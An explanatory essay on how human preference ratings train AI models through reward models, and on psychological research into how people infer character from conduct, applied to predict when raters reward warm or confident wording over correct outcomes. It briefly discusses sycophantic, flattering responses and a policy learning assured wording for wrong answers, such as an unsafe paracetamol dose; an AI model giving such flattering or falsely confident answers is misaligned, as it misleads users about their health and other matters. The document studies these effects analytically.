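# How human raters infer character from AI responses and what reward models absorb

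## How ratings of AI responses become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which responses are better. Developers have used it, along with other methods, on the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent, but its continuation of a question may not be a useful answer, so developers train it further in stages called post-training, which include RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the branch of engineering that works out how best to steer a system towards a goal.

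Developers turn to people because nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good answer. Judging is also easier than producing. Someone who could not write a decent poem about a goldfish can often say which of two is better. Lambert uses this example in *Lecture 8* of a course built on the book, and describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. However, many of the questions people ask an assistant do have right answers, and raters compare responses to those questions too.

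### Collecting preferences

In the simplest arrangement, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. The rater may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, annotators held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies. They could also add notes and an overall rating. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses side by side. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, can vote for one of two responses or declare a tie. Many products offer only a thumbs up and a thumbs down.

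Developers also decide how detailed a rater's answer can be. They can ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single response, or for a graded comparison of two responses, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. Most of this detail disappears before training, because developers usually reduce each comparison to a chosen response and a rejected one, with no record of how sure the rater was. Developers can also turn scores into pairs by matching the top-scored response to a prompt with a lower-scored one. Both formats therefore produce preference data.

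Such a record shows only that one rater judged the chosen response better than the others in the comparison. As Lambert points out in the book, all of the responses may be wrong, or all of them right, and a model can still learn from the choice.

Developers pay data vendors for much of this work. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer expects to discard a good part of the early batches. Buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI did publish the instructions it used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, under which raters ranked responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on responses from a recent version of the model in training, since models differ in how they write, so they collect them in rounds, 14 in the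 case of Meta's Llama 2.

One of the basic choices still unsettled is whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses, a question Lambert credits to the researcher John Schulman. That person may favor sycophantic responses, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A separate rater has less reason to favor them, but using one makes long conversations hard to collect, because someone has to choose each reply before the conversation can continue.

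### From preferences to a policy

Training involves far more responses than anyone could pay people to read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers run it on the recorded pairs and gradually adjust it so that the chosen response gets a higher number than the rejected one. A wider gap between the two numbers means a higher predicted probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response. Bradley and Terry published this method for turning comparisons into scores in 1952.

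The reward model gets the text and the rater's choice, but usually not the reason for it. If one rater picked a response for its accuracy and another picked it for its reassuring tone, the two records look identical. According to Lambert's lecture, the reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and the way the comparison was framed.

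The next step is to train the model that users will talk to, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it started. No rater needs to read any of these responses. Any feature that raises the score can become more common, regardless of why it raises the score.

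Some developers use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy directly on the recorded pairs without a separate reward model. The raters' choices matter just as much with this method as with RLHF. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to supervise models, counts both methods as standard tools.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. In mathematics and programming, developers can check a response automatically, by comparing it with a known solution or running the code, and reward the policy for passing. This check doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style or length. For open-ended tasks, the newer approach is to use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria.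 An AI judge, a language model that grades other models' responses, assesses each criterion, and the developer combines the results into one score.

AI judges can also make the pairwise choices in place of humans, and much of their appeal is their low price. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage worth protecting, and nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

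Anthropic and Google confirm in their own documents that they use human preferences in training, but they do not say how much weight those preferences carry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's (2026) summary of the training data for Gemini and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and material that vendors and experienced professionals create, but the company does not say whether any of this consists of ratings.

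Human raters' habits can still influence training when an AI judge rates the responses. AI judges need preference annotations for their own training, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains, and these may come from people or from another model. Some researchers also derive rubrics from pairwise comparisons.

Automatic checks are least applicable to advice, explanation and conversation, such as when people ask about their health or a quarrel at work. People also notice the manner of an answer most in these conversations.

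### Display and outcome

Suppose someone with a bad toothache asks an assistant how many 500-milligram paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. One response says the limit is probably eight in 24 hours, adds "I'm not entirely sure this applies to you", mentions that the limit can be lower for people who are underweight or have liver disease, and suggests checking the leaflet or asking a pharmacist. The other sympathizes about the pain, praises the question as sensible, and then says without qualification that twelve a day is perfectly safe.

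Eight is the usual adult maximum, 4 grams. Twelve tablets make 6 grams, enough to put the liver at risk.

The sympathy and flat certainty in the twelve-tablet answer suggest somebody who cares and knows the subject. Both are displays, meaning wording or manner that suggests a trait, whether or not the response bears it out. The outcome is what the response achieves, in this case whether the dose is right and what happens to a person who follows it. The eight-tablet answer plainly has the better outcome. Most people would probably expect the twelve-tablet answer to win on display, but this is less certain than it looks, because hedging (wording that expresses uncertainty) is also a display. A rater may take it as a sign of honesty or modesty, or as a sign of not knowing.

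A display can also be accurate. A kind tone can accompany good advice, and a hedge can match a real doubt. For a frightened user, some comfort may even be part of what the response was supposed to achieve, so kindness is partly a good outcome in itself. The problem starts when raters give a response credit for its wording that should depend on whether the dose is right.

A single pair like this would not show that it had, because the two answers differ in sympathy, praise, certainty and the number of tablets. A rater who picks the twelve-tablet answer may have liked its tone or believed that twelve is correct. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest the same, for instance by comparing the same dose with and without the hedge, or a right dose and a wrong one with the same hedge.

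### Judging through cues

A rater instructed to look for truthfulness might still choose the twelve-tablet answer. The most ordinary explanation is that the rater cannot see truthfulness directly and has to infer it from the words on the screen.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this situation in the mid-twentieth century with his lens model. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate it with a tourist in Manhattan who has to estimate the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot measure them, but can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbours, or think of a building back home. Each of these provides a cue, an observable feature that stands in for something the judge cannot observe. That unobserved thing, here the true height, is called the criterion. A cue's ecological validity is how closely it tracks the criterion,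 and cue utilization is how much weight the tourist gives it. The tourist's achievement is how closely the estimates match the true heights.

How well a cue predicts the truth (its validity) can differ from how much a judge relies on it (its utilization). *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) treats the truth and the judgment as two separate functions of the same cues. Accuracy then depends on how closely the judge's weights match the real ones, how consistently the judge applies them, and how well the cues predict the truth. If the wording of medical answers revealed nothing about whether the doses were right, even a sensible reader who relied on wording would do no better than chance.

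Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the model to AI responses, where a reader infers a quality such as informativeness from features such as length, formatting or refusal language. In the paracetamol case, the cues include the response's certainty, its sympathy and its mention of a pharmacist. A rater who knows nothing about paracetamol is right to favour confident answers if such answers are usually correct. Raters go wrong when they give a cue more weight than its validity supports.

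Raters get less feedback than the tourist, who hears the true height from the guide after every guess and so can learn which cues to trust. A rater who prefers the twelve-tablet answer will ordinarily go on to the next pair without learning whether that dose harmed anyone's liver. A pharmacist could judge the dose without the leaflet, but other raters can sometimes get a much better cue by reading it, if the instructions and the pay allow the time.

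### From wording to policy

The lens model by itself concerns inferences about the answer. The suspicion about character adds a step in which the rater infers from the wording that the speaker is caring, modest or expert, and then credits the answer with the qualities that such a person's answer would probably have. Ratings can teach a policy to show good character at the expense of being right or useful only if the wording shapes the rater's impression of the speaker, that impression affects the rating, the reward model learns this effect, and the policy learns it from the reward model. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. For example, a policy may sound warm because developers wrote warm example answers for it to imitate, with no rater involved.

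The chain from cue to inference to rating can break at any step. Raters can reward a display of character only if the responses they compare differ in it, and two drafts from one model may read almost alike. Raters may also infer nothing about character, either because they treat an assistant more like a calculator than an adviser or because they like a smooth answer only for being easy to read. Finally, a rater may form an impression of character but keep it out of the rating, for example by marking down a sympathetic answer they liked after looking up the dose it gave and finding it wrong.

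Even if raters reward displays of character, the reward model has to learn that pattern from thousands of choices by people who disagree about, for example, whether reassurance is soothing or cloying, so their preferences may partly cancel out. A reward model could also score assured wording highly because the assured answers in the data were more often correct, in which case the raters may have been choosing correctness.

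The last stage is training the policy, where automatic checks and AI judges may counteract what the raters taught. The policy also changes in response to the ratings. Once training rewards assured wording, the policy can learn to use it for wrong doses as readily as for right ones, and raters would then be able to infer less from that wording than before.

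## How people infer character from what someone does

People infer each other's character from what they do, and a rater who credits an answer with the virtues of an imagined speaker would be doing the same. Psychologists study this as person-centered moral judgment, in which people consider what an act shows about the person who did it, unlike act-centered judgment, which concerns only whether the act was wrong or did harm.

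Most psychological theories of moral judgment focus on acts, because psychologists started from philosophy. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if it brings about the best results, and deontologists hold that it is right if it follows certain rules and duties. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that ordinary people are often closer to a third tradition, the virtue ethics of Aristotle and Hume, and treat an act mainly as evidence about the person who did it.

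Judging character is useful because the person who did something will still be around afterwards to share work, borrow money or look after somebody's children, and it helps to know in advance whether that person will cooperate or cheat. Uhlmann and colleagues think people look above all for integrity, which suggests that someone will keep a bargain, and empathy, which suggests that they will avoid hurting others. A trivial act that reveals a lack of either can therefore affect people's judgment more than a harmful act that reveals no such lack. On this account, people still care about consequences, but often care more about what the act reveals about character.

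### What makes an act revealing

People learn little about someone's character from an act that has several plausible explanations. Someone who gives to charity may be generous or may want to be seen giving, whereas theft has fewer flattering explanations, so people learn more from bad acts than from good ones. They also draw stronger conclusions from behavior that is rare or extreme, from quick and easy decisions, from emotion that looks genuine, and from acts that involve personal sacrifice.

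People can find less harmful behavior more informative about someone's character than more harmful behavior. In a 2014 experiment by Zhu, Uhlmann and Diermeier, participants read about either a manager who mistreated only his Black employees or one who mistreated everybody. The second manager harmed far more people, but participants found the bigoted manager's behavior more informative about his character.

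Observers want to know the state of mind behind an act. Critcher, Helzer and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Moral character evaluation*, compare the problem to judging whether a car works. Flashing brake lights are a good sign only if someone has just pressed the pedal. Similarly, a good act counts in someone's favor when a suitable thought or feeling came before it. Observers cannot see that thought or feeling, so they guess it from the situation and then look at what the person does.

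### When the lesser wrong looks worse

In January 2009 an American television program gave the title "The Worst Person in the World" to John Thain, the former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. He had spent $28,000 of company money on office curtains while cutting thousands of jobs. His yearly compensation of $83.1 million drew much less anger. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) tried to explain why a small expense can cause more outrage than a far larger one.

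In one study, 81 adults compared two candidates for chief executive of a manufacturing firm. One wanted a salary of $2 million a year. The other wanted $1 million a year and a signing bonus worth $40,000. Each participant read that the bonus was cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with the candidate's own portrait. On a scale from −3 (definitely hire the expensive candidate) to 3 (definitely hire the cheap one), the average rating was 0.83 for the cash, −0.54 for the plain table and −1.04 for the engraved table. On average, participants who read about either table preferred the candidate who cost almost $1 million a year more.

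They also rated the request for a table as more revealing than the rival's request for a high salary. Across the experiment, the more revealing participants found the less expensive candidate's request compared with his rival's, the worse they thought of him. But this measure accounted for only about a fifth of the effect of the bonus, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants also considered the firm's interests. They expected the candidate who asked for the table to make worse business decisions, and a bad chief executive can easily lose a company more than a million dollars.

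A stricter test is whether people will rate one act as less wrong than another yet think worse of the person who did it, a pattern psychologists call an act-person dissociation. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this with a story about two men who learn that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. On average, the 68 students who compared the men thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person.

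The result held when 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100. Participants rated the attack on the woman as more wrong (80, against 73 for the attack on the cat), but they rated the cat's attacker as having worse character (61, against 51 for the woman's attacker). The effect therefore does not depend on having two cases to compare, which is relevant to AI because raters sometimes compare responses and sometimes rate them one at a time.

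Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier (2014), in *When Actions Speak Volumes*, used examples closer to everyday life than attacks on cats. They told 82 American adults about a manager who punches a coworker and another who mutters a racial slur about a coworker to himself. Participants who judged the acts thought the punch was worse, but those who judged the men thought slightly worse of the one who used the slur.

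People can think an act is right and still think less of the person who does it. Uhlmann and colleagues review experiments that Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum published in 2013. In one, participants agreed that throwing an injured man off a sinking lifeboat was the correct way to save the other passengers, but suspected anyone who did it of wanting to save himself. In others, a hospital administrator refused to pay for one boy's operation and instead bought equipment that would save many more patients. Participants praised the decision but thought less of the man, because he seemed to lack empathy. They still rated him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy, which suggests that the traits people want in someone depend on the job.

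### Quick decisions

The speed of a decision does no good or harm by itself, so it is a convenient way to test whether people infer motives. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a parking lot. Justin decides what to do quickly, while Nate deliberates for a long time. Participants thought better of Justin than of Nate when both men handed in the wallet, and worse of him when both kept the money.

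The experimenters propose that when one motive is much stronger than the other, people decide quickly. A fast decision therefore suggests certainty, and certainty suggests that the person was barely tempted the other way. They tested this by giving 553 students another story, in which a wealthy employer with doubtful intentions offers to triple a struggling mother's salary if she lets him adopt her son. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. Students condemned her more for a quick yes than for a slow one. They thought only a little better of her for a quick no than for a slow one, and that difference could have been chance. Their ratings of her certainty and motives fitted the proposed explanation.

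Philip Tetlock and colleagues had reported in 2000 that people thought worse of a hospital director the longer he deliberated over whether to fund a child's transplant, whatever he decided. Critcher and colleagues repeated the version in which the director lets the child die, using the original wording and 181 students, and found the opposite. The students' punitiveness toward the director was 4.15 on a nine-point scale when he decided quickly and 3.39 when he decided slowly.

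This does not apply directly to a confident or hesitant answer. Hesitation over a wallet suggests greed, but hesitation over a dose of paracetamol does not, because there is no temptation to get the dose wrong. Speed can mislead even in moral matters, since people also hesitate when they have not yet seen what is at stake. McManus (2024) notes that on some philosophical accounts, including Kant's, a person who has to work at doing right deserves particular credit for it.

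### Warmth, competence and honesty

People judge one another on ability as well as morals. A widely used model of impressions, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick summarized in 2007, has two main dimensions. Warmth is whether someone means well, and competence is whether they can act on their intentions. A kind doctor who often misdiagnoses patients is high in warmth and low in competence, and a skilled fraudster is the reverse.

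Later researchers divided warmth into sociability, which covers friendliness, and morality, which covers honesty, sincerity and trustworthiness, because a charming person can still be dishonest. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that moral traits shape an overall impression more than sociability does. The distinction matters for AI responses because they give mixed signals about character. In the toothache example, the sympathy and praise are sociable, the flat certainty suggests competence, and the hedge may seem honest enough to make up for seeming less competent.

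In *Forming Evaluations of Moral Character*, Landy and Perry (2024) studied which traits matter most when people judge someone's morals and how people combine what they know. Across five studies with 720 participants, the most important traits were honesty, helpfulness, compassion, loyalty and responsibility. In a summary for the Cognitive Science Society, *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?*, they illustrate a conflict between honesty and compassion with Sam, who tells a colleague that a new haircut looks terrible. People care about both Sam's honesty and Sam's lack of compassion, but a little more about the honesty. The studies also found that the more often a person showed a moral trait, the better participants judged that person to be, even at extreme levels.

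Participants seemed to take a simple average of everything relevant. Suppose Sam scores 9 for honesty and 3 for compassion, which averages 6. Learning that Sam is also moderately loyal, a 6, would leave that average unchanged, but a judge who added up virtues would think more of Sam. If raters average in this way, a third polite phrase may not improve their impression of an already polite response, and a merely pleasant phrase may weaken a stronger impression.

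Simple averaging is hard to reconcile with the marble table, where a single request seemed to outweigh a candidate's comparable background and much lower price. One possible explanation is that Landy and Perry tested how people combine traits they already know about, while people had to guess the job candidates' traits from what they asked for. A revealing act may matter because it changes several of the scores that go into the average. The title of another modeling paper, *Different Algorithmic Models Underlie Virtue and Vice Attributions*, indicates that the rule may also differ between good and bad traits.

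### Bias or sound inference?

Uhlmann and colleagues defend person-centered judgment against the charge that it is a collection of errors. In one of their examples, an executive launches a product purely for profit, knowing how it will affect the environment. People call the effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial, although the executive cares equally little about the environment in both cases. On the person-centered reading, people are responding to the values he has shown, which are a reasonable guide to what he will do next.

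Other examples are harder to defend. Mark Alicke found in 1992 that people were more likely to see a speeding driver as the cause of an accident if he was rushing home to hide cocaine than if he was rushing home to hide a present. In a 2006 experiment by Pizarro and colleagues, people remembered a restaurant bill as larger when the customer had deliberately left without paying than when he had forgotten to pay. Uhlmann and colleagues call such effects irrational only if the information about character is irrelevant. That view is lenient in the restaurant case, since the customer's intention didn't change the price of the meal.

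Relevance matters to participants too. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues first told participants about a man who takes his roommate's ice cream or spoils a television show for him, making clear whether he meant to. They then described his character and let participants revise their blame on a scale from −3 to 3. Learning that he was dishonest raised blame by 1.76 points on average, and learning that he was honest lowered it by 0.52. Participants already knew his intentions, so they were not just using his character to guess them. In a second experiment, relevant traits such as selfishness moved blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction, but irrelevant ones such as poor hygiene moved it by a negligible 0.14. This counts against the strongest person-centered theories, on which any bad trait should increase blame.

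People can also infer character from an act and then let that inference influence how they judge the act. In a further experiment, Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier asked 249 Americans to compare stealing a car with privately defacing a picture of Martin Luther King, Jr. Participants who judged the acts first distinguished between the acts and the character of the people who did them. Those who judged character first were then more likely to call the defacing the more immoral act, although they had learned nothing new about it.

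Impressions of character can reflect real differences between people, but any single observer's impression is unreliable. Animal cruelty does predict other antisocial behavior, so participants may have been right about the man who attacked the cat. *What is the moral person like?* (2024), which combined several perspectives on the same people, found that those higher in shared moral character were more conscientious and donated more in a laboratory game. But *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports from the same research that perceptions of character are highly idiosyncratic.

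How useful it is to judge character also depends on the decision. A board hiring a chief executive can't foresee most of what that person will do over the coming years, so it makes sense to weigh character. A rater already has the finished answer, and if they can check it, an impression of who might have written it adds little. A rater who can't check the answer is closer to the board's position, as is a user deciding which assistant to rely on next month.

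### Do the experiments replicate?

Many of these samples are small, and psychology has a poor record of replication. In *The pipeline project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016) had 25 research groups repeat ten unpublished experiments by Uhlmann and his collaborators. Six of the experiments tested the person-centered account. One compared a diner who leaves the full tip in pennies with a diner who leaves less money in bills. Another concerned a company that gives to charity and then spends even more advertising the gift. In the original experiment, people thought worse of this company than of one that gave nothing.

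The largest original sample was 265 people, and the combined replication samples ranged from 1,542 to 3,647. Six of the ten effects passed every criterion. Another replicated at a significantly smaller size, one replicated consistently only in the original culture, and two failed. Even if both failures were among the six person-centered experiments, the other four would have at least partial support, so the evidence still supports the core of the account. Landy and Uhlmann (2018), in *Morality is Personal*, call the supporting results "highly replicable", which slightly overstates this record. The test also favored replication, because Uhlmann's team supplied the experiments and invited laboratories where they expected the effects to appear.

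### Why cost makes a signal reliable

Observers trust an act more when the person has to give something up to do it. In 1973, Michael Spence used a model of hiring, which Tannenbaum and colleagues cite, to explain why this can be reasonable. Employers in the model can see an applicant's education but not their ability. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1. Each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker only 0.5, perhaps because able people find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everybody else.

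Reaching the threshold raises any worker's pay by 1. It costs a less able worker *y*, which is not worth paying if *y* is more than 1, and an able worker *y*/2, which is worth paying if *y* is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only able workers study, and employers are right to trust the diploma even if nobody learned anything from the courses. The signal works because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If education cost both the same, either both would study or neither would, and employers could not use the diploma to tell them apart.

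Giving advice often demands more of people who lack the qualities the advice suggests. A long, considered reply takes up someone's evening, which a person who cares gives more readily than one who doesn't. An adviser who sounds certain but is repeatedly wrong loses clients, so sounding certain is riskier for bad advisers than for good ones.

Generated text weakens this condition. A language model can add a sympathetic sentence or a modest hedge with about the same small amount of computation whether the rest of the answer is right or wrong. It gives up no free time to write a long answer, and it has no clients of its own to lose. These features are therefore weaker signals in Spence's sense, because a bad answer can include them as easily as a good one.

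Wording can still carry information. If a developer trains a model to hedge only when it is likely to be wrong, its hedges are a useful sign of possible error. But they are reliable because of that training, which a rater cannot see in the sentence. Substance is harder to fake, since a correct explanation of why liver disease lowers the safe dose of paracetamol requires the facts, though a rater may need to know those facts to recognize that the explanation is correct.

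### What this predicts for raters

None of these experiments involved AI responses, and most concerned theft, cruelty or selfishness, which have little in common with dosage advice. If raters judge an assistant's answers much as they judge a person's conduct, the experiments still suggest several predictions.

1. Between equally accurate answers, raters should prefer the one that seems honest and concerned. Signs of honesty, such as admitting a mistake, should help more than friendliness does.

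2. Displays should matter most, and outcomes least, when raters cannot check the answer. Outcomes should regain their weight once a rater watches the code fail or reads the leaflet.

3. A display should help more when the trait seems relevant to the task. Sympathy should do more for advice about a bereavement than for a tax calculation.

4. Flat certainty should divide raters who have a view of the answer. Those who think it right should like it better for being certain, and those who think it wrong should mark it down further than a hedged version. Raters with no idea may simply take certainty for competence.

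5. A small fault that suggests bad character should cost more than a larger one that looks innocent. Raters may forgive an arithmetic slip with expensive consequences sooner than a sneer or an invented reference that did no damage.

6. Stock phrases should lose their effect as raters meet them in every answer, because common behavior reveals little. Laid on too thickly they may even backfire, like the charity advertisements.

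7. "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which assistant would you rather have?" should sometimes produce different winners, and asking about the assistant first should pull the accuracy ratings towards the favorite. If the two questions always produced the same winner, there would be little need to bring character into an explanation of the ratings.

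## Whether people judge machines by character or by results

These predictions assume that raters judge an assistant's answers much as they judge a person's conduct. The main objection comes from *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), which concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If raters treat AI responses this way, they should care whether the paracetamol dose is right and give little credit for a kind or modest manner.

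### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

Hidalgo and colleagues wrote two versions of each story, identical except that a human acts in one and a machine in the other. In one story, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave. In another, an attempt to save a coastal town from a tsunami fails. They randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either humans or machines. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, count more than 80 experiments.

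The team then built a statistical model that predicts how wrong people think an action is from how harmful and intentional they think it is. As Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, wrongness rises almost entirely with perceived harm for machines, but with harm multiplied by perceived intention for humans. Suppose two actions each score 0.8 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, but one scores 0.1 for intention and the other 0.9. In this simplified form, the wrongness scores are 0.08 and 0.72 if a human acted, and 0.8 for both if a machine did. People therefore excuse a human's accident more readily than a machine's.

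Participants also tended to rate human actions as either highly intentional or hardly intentional at all, while their ratings of machines' intentions fell in a narrower range. In stories about biased hiring and admissions, they condemned humans more than machines for making a biased decision and gave humans more credit for correcting one.

If this holds for raters, a kind phrase or a sneer would affect their judgment of an assistant less than their judgment of a person. They would judge an honest mistake no more leniently for being honest. The prediction that they penalize a small fault suggesting bad character more than a larger, innocent one would probably be wrong.

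However, raters who judged only by outcomes could still choose the wrong answer. The model concerns the harm people perceive, and participants learned from the stories what had happened. A rater who believes the unqualified statement that twelve tablets are safe perceives no harm. Confident wording can mislead that rater about the dose without creating any impression of the speaker, so the objection applies only to the part of the chain that involves character.

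### How far a machine's apparent mind matters

Psychologists often describe how people perceive minds using two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Zhang and colleagues tested whether people judge a machine more as they would a human when it seems to have more agency or experience.

Their 625 British participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines differed by a few words, which presented Alice as capable or incapable of agency and as capable or incapable of experience. Participants then read nine scenarios. In one, Alice plagiarizes song lyrics. In another, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. They rated each action for wrongness, harm and intention, and the researchers fitted this equation:

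wrongness = constant + *a* × harm + *b* × intention + *c* × harm × intention

All three ratings run from 0 to 1. The last column below shows the wrongness the equation predicts for the worst possible accident, with harm at 1 and intention at 0.

| Who acted | Constant | Harm (*a*) | Intention (*b*) | Harm × intention (*c*) | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.37 |
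| All machines together | 0.199 | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.53 |
| Low-agency machines | 0.198 | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.58 |
| High-agency machines | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.41 |

Harm counted for more when a machine acted than when a human did, but intention still counted for both, so the slogan about intentions and outcomes exaggerates the difference. At a typical harm level of 0.4, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.46 to the predicted wrongness of a human's action and 0.28 to a machine's.

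People judged machines much more like humans when the machines had high agency. Averaged over every combination of harm and intention, the gap between judgments of machines and humans was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones. Experience had no consistent effect.

The experiment is better evidence that people discount accidental harm by high-agency machines than that they give more weight to those machines' intentions. Participants put less weight on harm for high-agency machines in both versions of the analysis, except when intention was high. But in the version that adjusts for differences between participants, they also put less weight on intention, except in very harmful scenarios.

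Wrongness ratings also measure how people judge an act, but raters' inferences about character concern the agent. In *Artificial virtue*, Gamez, Shank and colleagues (2020) asked participants directly about character after they read stories of virtuous and vicious behavior. Participants attributed both virtue and vice to AI, but less strongly than to humans who did the same things. Shank, North and colleagues (2021) found the same in two experiments, with 613 and 584 participants, reported in *Can Mind Perception Explain Virtuous Character Judgments of Artificial Intelligence?* Perceived mind statistically accounted for part of the difference, and in these experiments perceived experience mattered more than perceived agency.

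Judgments of blame and character may depend on different things, which would explain why that result seems to contradict the Alice experiment. People may hold a machine that can plan to a human standard of blame because it could have avoided the accident. But it may have to feel something to count as kind or brave.

### Where chatbots fit

The machines in Hidalgo's stories mostly dig, drive or make decisions about people. An assistant holds a conversation, which might make it seem much more like a person. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues compared such systems in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They asked 975 Americans to each rate half of a set of 26 entities, including AI systems, animals and objects, on scales from 0 to 100.

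Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's, and its moral agency about the same as a cat's. Moral agency covered how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone and how much it would deserve blame for a bad outcome. A Tesla with self-driving software scored 55, the highest of any AI and about the same as a chimpanzee, compared with 94 for an adult human.

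A chatbot's role seemed to affect how much moral agency people attributed to it. Participants rated Replika, a companion, and Wysa, which offers mental health support, higher on moral agency than ChatGPT, although they thought all three were about equally able to plan and control themselves. People may therefore be more likely to judge the character of an assistant that comforts them than of one that summarizes documents.

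If people see so little mind in ChatGPT, we would expect them to judge it mainly by outcomes. But these participants saw only a picture and two sentences about each entity, whereas a rater reads what the assistant writes. Ladak and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts.

How an AI is described can greatly change how people rate its mind. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) invented an assistant called Corion. In one experiment, participants who read that Corion acted independently rated its mind about 28 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than those who read that it did not. In another, describing Corion as able to sense and feel raised the rating by about 45 points. A chatbot that writes as though it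 has feelings might have a similar effect. But participants learned about Corion's feelings from a list of facts they had no reason to doubt, and people may discount a chatbot's own claim to feel.

### Moral advice from an AI

The responses raters read are more like advice than like a story about an excavator. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied whether people trust an AI adviser less when it recommends harming one person to help more people. They called this advice utilitarian, after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

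In the first study, 1,008 British participants considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find a group of people in hiding. They gave their own opinion, read a recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser, and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. The recommendation either appealed to the greater good or said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences, and human and AI advisers gave the same reasons for each position.

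People trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, an instance of algorithm aversion. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less when the death was the means of saving the others, as with the baby, but more when it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with only one person in it. Much of this reflected participants' agreement with the advice. But after Myers and Everett adjusted for each participant's own view, advisers who refused to sacrifice anybody were trusted more in both kinds of dilemma.

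The remaining advantage is hard to explain if people judge an AI only by results, because the dilemmas ended before anyone acted on the advice. Participants seem to have treated the reasoning as evidence about the adviser, as people did in 2016 experiments by Everett and others when a human endorsed pushing one man off a footbridge to save five.

At least in the second study, which had 1,030 participants, endorsing a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers, after the same adjustment. Participants expected utilitarian advice from an AI and were more surprised when it gave non-utilitarian advice. People learn little about a particular AI from advice they already expect any AI to give.

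Good advice also improved an AI adviser's reputation less than a human's. The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser again. With an AI adviser this link was weaker or even reversed, as if participants thought the good answer was a fluke. A display of character helps an assistant in the long run only if users believe that the next answer will come from the same character.

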